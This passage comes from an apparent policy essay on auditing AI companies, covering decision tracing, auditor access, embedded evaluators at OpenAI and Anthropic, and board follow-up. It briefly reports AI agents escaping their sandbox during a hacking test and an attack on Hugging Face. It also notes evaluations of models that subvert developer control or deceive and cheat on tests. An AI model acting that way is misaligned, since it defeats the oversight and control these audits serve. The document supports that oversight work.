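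They also recommend that companies be able to carry out a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks. This is still slow compared with an AI incident. A rapid review begun on 26 May 2026, around the time an OpenAI team noticed its agents' messages, would have finished between 7 July, when the company resumed cyber evaluations, and 21 July, when it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Someone on shift therefore has to stop a run, and auditors can find out why if nobody does.

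Software can check some rules continuously. For example, it could alert the auditors whenever a run restarts without two recorded approvals. Someone then has to check the software, which Gomez and colleagues describe as a potential "infinite regress". It would be reasonable to stop at a yearly test in which people deliberately break a few rules to see whether the software detects it.

### Which secrets auditors need

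Professional standards entitle internal auditors to all the information they need. In an AI company, this could include the model weights, which would be disastrous to lose. Gomez and colleagues therefore divide information into four tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Sensitivity | What auditors can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes | Low | Who is supposed to decide |
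| Procedural | Instructions, system documents | Moderate | Whether the controls are well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high | Whether staff follow the procedures |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, weights | Highest | How the models and systems behave |

A company can reduce the risk of leaks without refusing auditors access, either by having them work on a secure system from which they cannot copy anything or by limiting how long they have access. OpenAI gave the evaluation organisation Apollo Research limited access to the written reasoning of two of its models, o3 and o4-mini, so it could look for scheming. If auditors still can't see enough, professional standards let them give only "limited assurance", and they should explain what they could not check.

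The risk of leaks is a good reason to restrict audits of models, but a weak reason to refuse an audit of decision rights. To find out who approved a restart, for example, auditors need documents, interviews and a few logs, but not the weights or the training method.

### Tracing ten decisions

Suppose the board of an AI company wants to know whether its rules about decisions describe what happens in practice. Its internal auditors choose ten decisions from the past six months, five at random and five because the stakes were high. Executives should not choose them, because they would naturally pick the ones with the best paperwork. The auditors can start with machine records of runs, permissions and alerts, together with employees' warnings and incident files. They should not work only from minutes of meetings, because the restart of a run won't appear there if nobody thought of it as a decision.

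For each decision, the auditors use the times of messages and alerts to establish who knew about it while there was still time to act. They don't rely on memory alone, because people are likely to remember their own actions too favorably. They identify who made the decision from the approval or command that carried it out. To check whether someone could have stopped it, they ask that person to stop a harmless run, at night if the decision was made at night. They also interview people separately and ask each one who was in charge.

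The table shows what they might find.

| Decision | Who knew in time | Who decided | Who could have stopped it | What the rules required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a large training run | Research, security | Head of research | Research or security | Security's agreement |
| Begin a hacking test without refusals | Research | Test manager | Test manager, but only by day | Risk officer's review; someone able to stop it on every shift |
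| Restart the test after an alert | Server team | Nobody on record | Engineer on shift | Approval by two units |
| Let another run continue after an alert | Engineer on shift | Engineer on shift | Nobody awake, as she had no password | Engineer able to stop the run |
| Let staff use a new model | Safety, security | Deployment committee | Committee or security | Committee's approval |
| Let an agent edit training code | One engineer | The same engineer | Security, had it known | Nothing |
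| Make a fourth small update | Training team | Training team | Head of research, had she known | New tests after a large update |
| Release the model | Advisers, board committee | Chief executive | Chief executive or board | Chief executive's approval |
| Reject an employee's warning | Head of product | Head of product | Chief executive, had she known | A copy to the board |
| Wait six days to tell a hacked company | Lawyers, security | General counsel | Chief executive, had she known | Notice within 24 hours |

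The large training run, the new model for staff and the public release followed the rules. Companies usually document decisions like these well, so an auditor who looked only at them would have found nothing wrong. The hacking test, its restart, the alert, the employee's warning and the late notice did not match the rules. The agent's new permission and the fourth update broke no rule, but they show that the rules need changing.

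The auditors deliberately chose half of the ten decisions for their high stakes, so finding problems in seven does not mean that 70% of the company's decisions have problems. A clean result would not prove much either, because even if a quarter of all decisions broke the rules, ten random ones would all look clean about 6% of the time.

The auditors send their report to the board and the executives at the same time. Executives can correct the facts and add a reply, but they cannot change the conclusions. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving each finding a rating, an explanation of the impact, a recommendation, the managers' response and a named owner. A finding on the restart might read: "High. Nobody approved the restart of a test in which agents had left their sandbox. The same agents could have escaped again. Block restarts until two units have approved them. Owner: head of research, by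 1 March." In April the auditors would test the block by trying to restart a harmless run with only one approval.

If tracing each decision takes four days of an auditor's time, an audit of ten decisions takes 40 days. Gomez and colleagues' sample audit plan sets aside 80 days for incident response and 100 for tests of a model's hacking ability. In their sample finding, a company had deleted its conversation logs under its normal rules before anyone could investigate. Deleting records of approvals and alerts would also ruin an audit of decision rights, so a company should keep them at least until the auditors have finished examining the period they cover.

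### When an audit becomes a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power made the best-known criticism of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). The book describes how audits spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors increasingly examined an organisation's control systems rather than the work itself, and organisations learned to produce the records that auditors wanted. Audits could then reassure people without improving the work, and when an audit failed, people usually called for more auditing.

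Governance audits are especially open to this criticism because they are cheap only when auditors rely on documents. Schuett acknowledges in a footnote that even an audit with little substance may give an organisation legitimacy. He also tells developers that the first to set up an internal audit unit would probably get most of the publicity benefits. A company could get that publicity by announcing the unit, even if the unit never found anything.

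Tracing past decisions is harder to reduce to a formality, because the auditors start with what happened and test whether people can use the powers they have on paper. A board can also test the auditors by asking an outside firm to retrace three of the ten decisions, without seeing the auditors' conclusions, to check whether they overlooked any missing approvals. The board should also be suspicious if the auditors find nothing for two years while the company reorganises every few months.

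Power's criticism is a reason to design audits carefully, but it doesn't show that audits are useless. Without audits, directors would have to trust the same executives and would have even less information to check their claims against.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside organisations have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. They tested GPT-5 for hacking, scheming and the ability to work alone for long periods, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised evaluators "employee-like access" at his company, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

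By late November the arrangements that the two companies had announced looked like this:

| Examiner | Who appoints and pays | What the examiner can see | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, at Anthropic | Anthropic appoints and pays | Access like an employee's, with details still open in September | Reporting terms still open in September |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | OpenAI appoints | Selected models, code and training records; staff whom OpenAI selects | The public, in two reports |
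| METR, at OpenAI | OpenAI appoints; METR takes no payment for its risk assessments | Records and saved versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI, with public reports planned |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI appoints | Models, safety documents and researchers approved in advance | OpenAI and the public |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | OpenAI appoints | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

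Faculty belongs to the consulting company Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays for Faculty's evaluation and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A harsh report could damage a partnership worth far more to Accenture than the evaluation, though Faculty may still do excellent work. Evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded examiners shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

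OpenAI announced its four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and cheating (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire studies what happens inside models, and its work looks more like a service to OpenAI's researchers than an audit.

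The assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

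OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If another employee approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Suppose 200 people worked on a training run and 10 have serious worries about it. If Apollo interviewed 20 people at random, it would have about a 66% chance of meeting at least one of the 10. If OpenAI picks the 20, readers of the report can't tell what the chance was. Apollo could ask to choose some of its interviewees at random, even if only five.

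Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out Apollo's terms for publication. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how the redactions limit its conclusions. These rights are valuable because readers will at least know where the gaps are. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots do not meet Altman's promise, but welcomes them because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible organisations.

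None of the four pilots, as OpenAI describes them, covers who decides what inside the company. The assessors will study models, tests and monitors, so they may discover that a monitor failed without learning whether the engineer who saw its alert could have stopped the run. Tracing decisions is still left to internal auditors, if the company has any. The assessors' findings about models may also not apply outside the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure such results mean much beyond a test's particular settings.

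### Who controls the examiners

An examiner who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from a developer, and a harsh report would reduce its chance of keeping the work for the next five years from 90% to 60%. The report would cost the firm $1.5 million in expected income. If the board appointed the firm for a fixed, non-renewable term, this cost would disappear, but the company would lose an experienced auditor at the end of each term.

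An outside examiner that refuses payment from AI developers is less dependent on them, but it still needs them for access. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR could lose that access by offending them. Funding from governments or foundations would not remove this dependence unless the examiner also had a right of access.

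Control over publication has been another source of conflict. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports as recently as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before control what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wants to redact confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

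The companies fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators and preventing evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. The restriction on working at two companies is reasonable, although it will reduce the already small supply of available experts. Having employees watch could do more harm, because an employee is unlikely to speak openly to an evaluator while a colleague listens. The company could monitor what evaluators copy and send without sitting in on their interviews.

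Examiners also need a way to find out what the company has not given them. The METR and Redwood researchers originally planned to spend only two days at OpenAI. They received a more complete set of transcripts on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps in the data. A stricter time limit could have left them with a misleading picture even if nobody had meant to mislead them.

### The White House accord and state rules

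The White House accord of 29 September 2026 could extend outside examination to more companies. NPR reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord also provides for a board committee. This could matter more at Meta and Google, whose published safety frameworks mention no such committee, than at OpenAI, which already has one.

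The accord is a voluntary, one-page document that does not specify how the reviews should work. A company can choose its own examiner, pay for a short visit and decide who reads the result. OpenAI presents its four pilots as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro. The pilots are much more detailed than the accord requires, so another signatory could do far less and still claim to have met its commitments. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that funding, access and reporting lines were unsettled.

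Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits, so that examinations do not depend on a chief executive's promise. California's planned register of AI auditors can show who is in the business and make bad work easier to trace. The two measures complement each other, but they would not be enough to make an auditor independent. If a developer may choose any registered firm, pay it and replace it the next year, the firm still has the $1.5 million incentive to be lenient. A regulator could instead choose the auditor from the register, charge the developer for the work and receive the full report directly, while the public received a version without trade secrets.

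An annual audit would also need to trace real decisions. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its published framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, does not name the body responsible, so almost any approval could satisfy it. Tracing decisions would show whether such a body exists and whether anyone consults it.

### Boards that receive reports and do nothing

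A good audit achieves little if the directors don't act on it. They may not understand the finding, may not want a conflict with a successful chief executive, or may have too many reports to read. Schuett warns of "assurance fatigue" and recommends that auditors, evaluators and other checkers coordinate their work and submit joint reports where appropriate. This saves the directors time, but the editor of a joint report may leave out a doubt that one checker raised. Attaching each checker's own conclusions to a short joint summary would avoid most of this loss.

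The board can also decide in advance what happens if it fails to act. For each serious finding, it could have 30 days to approve a repair or explain in writing why it accepts the risk. If it did neither, the activity in question would stop. In the worked audit, this rule would block further hacking tests until the directors decided what to do about the missing approvals. An executive who wanted the tests to resume would have a reason to press the board for a decision.

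Some activities should not stop by default while the board deliberates. If auditors found a fault in a monitor, switching it off would make things worse, so the company should stop the monitored work instead. The company could also let its outside evaluators publish how many serious findings are more than 30 days old. That number would reveal no trade secrets, and directors would know that the public could see their failure to respond.
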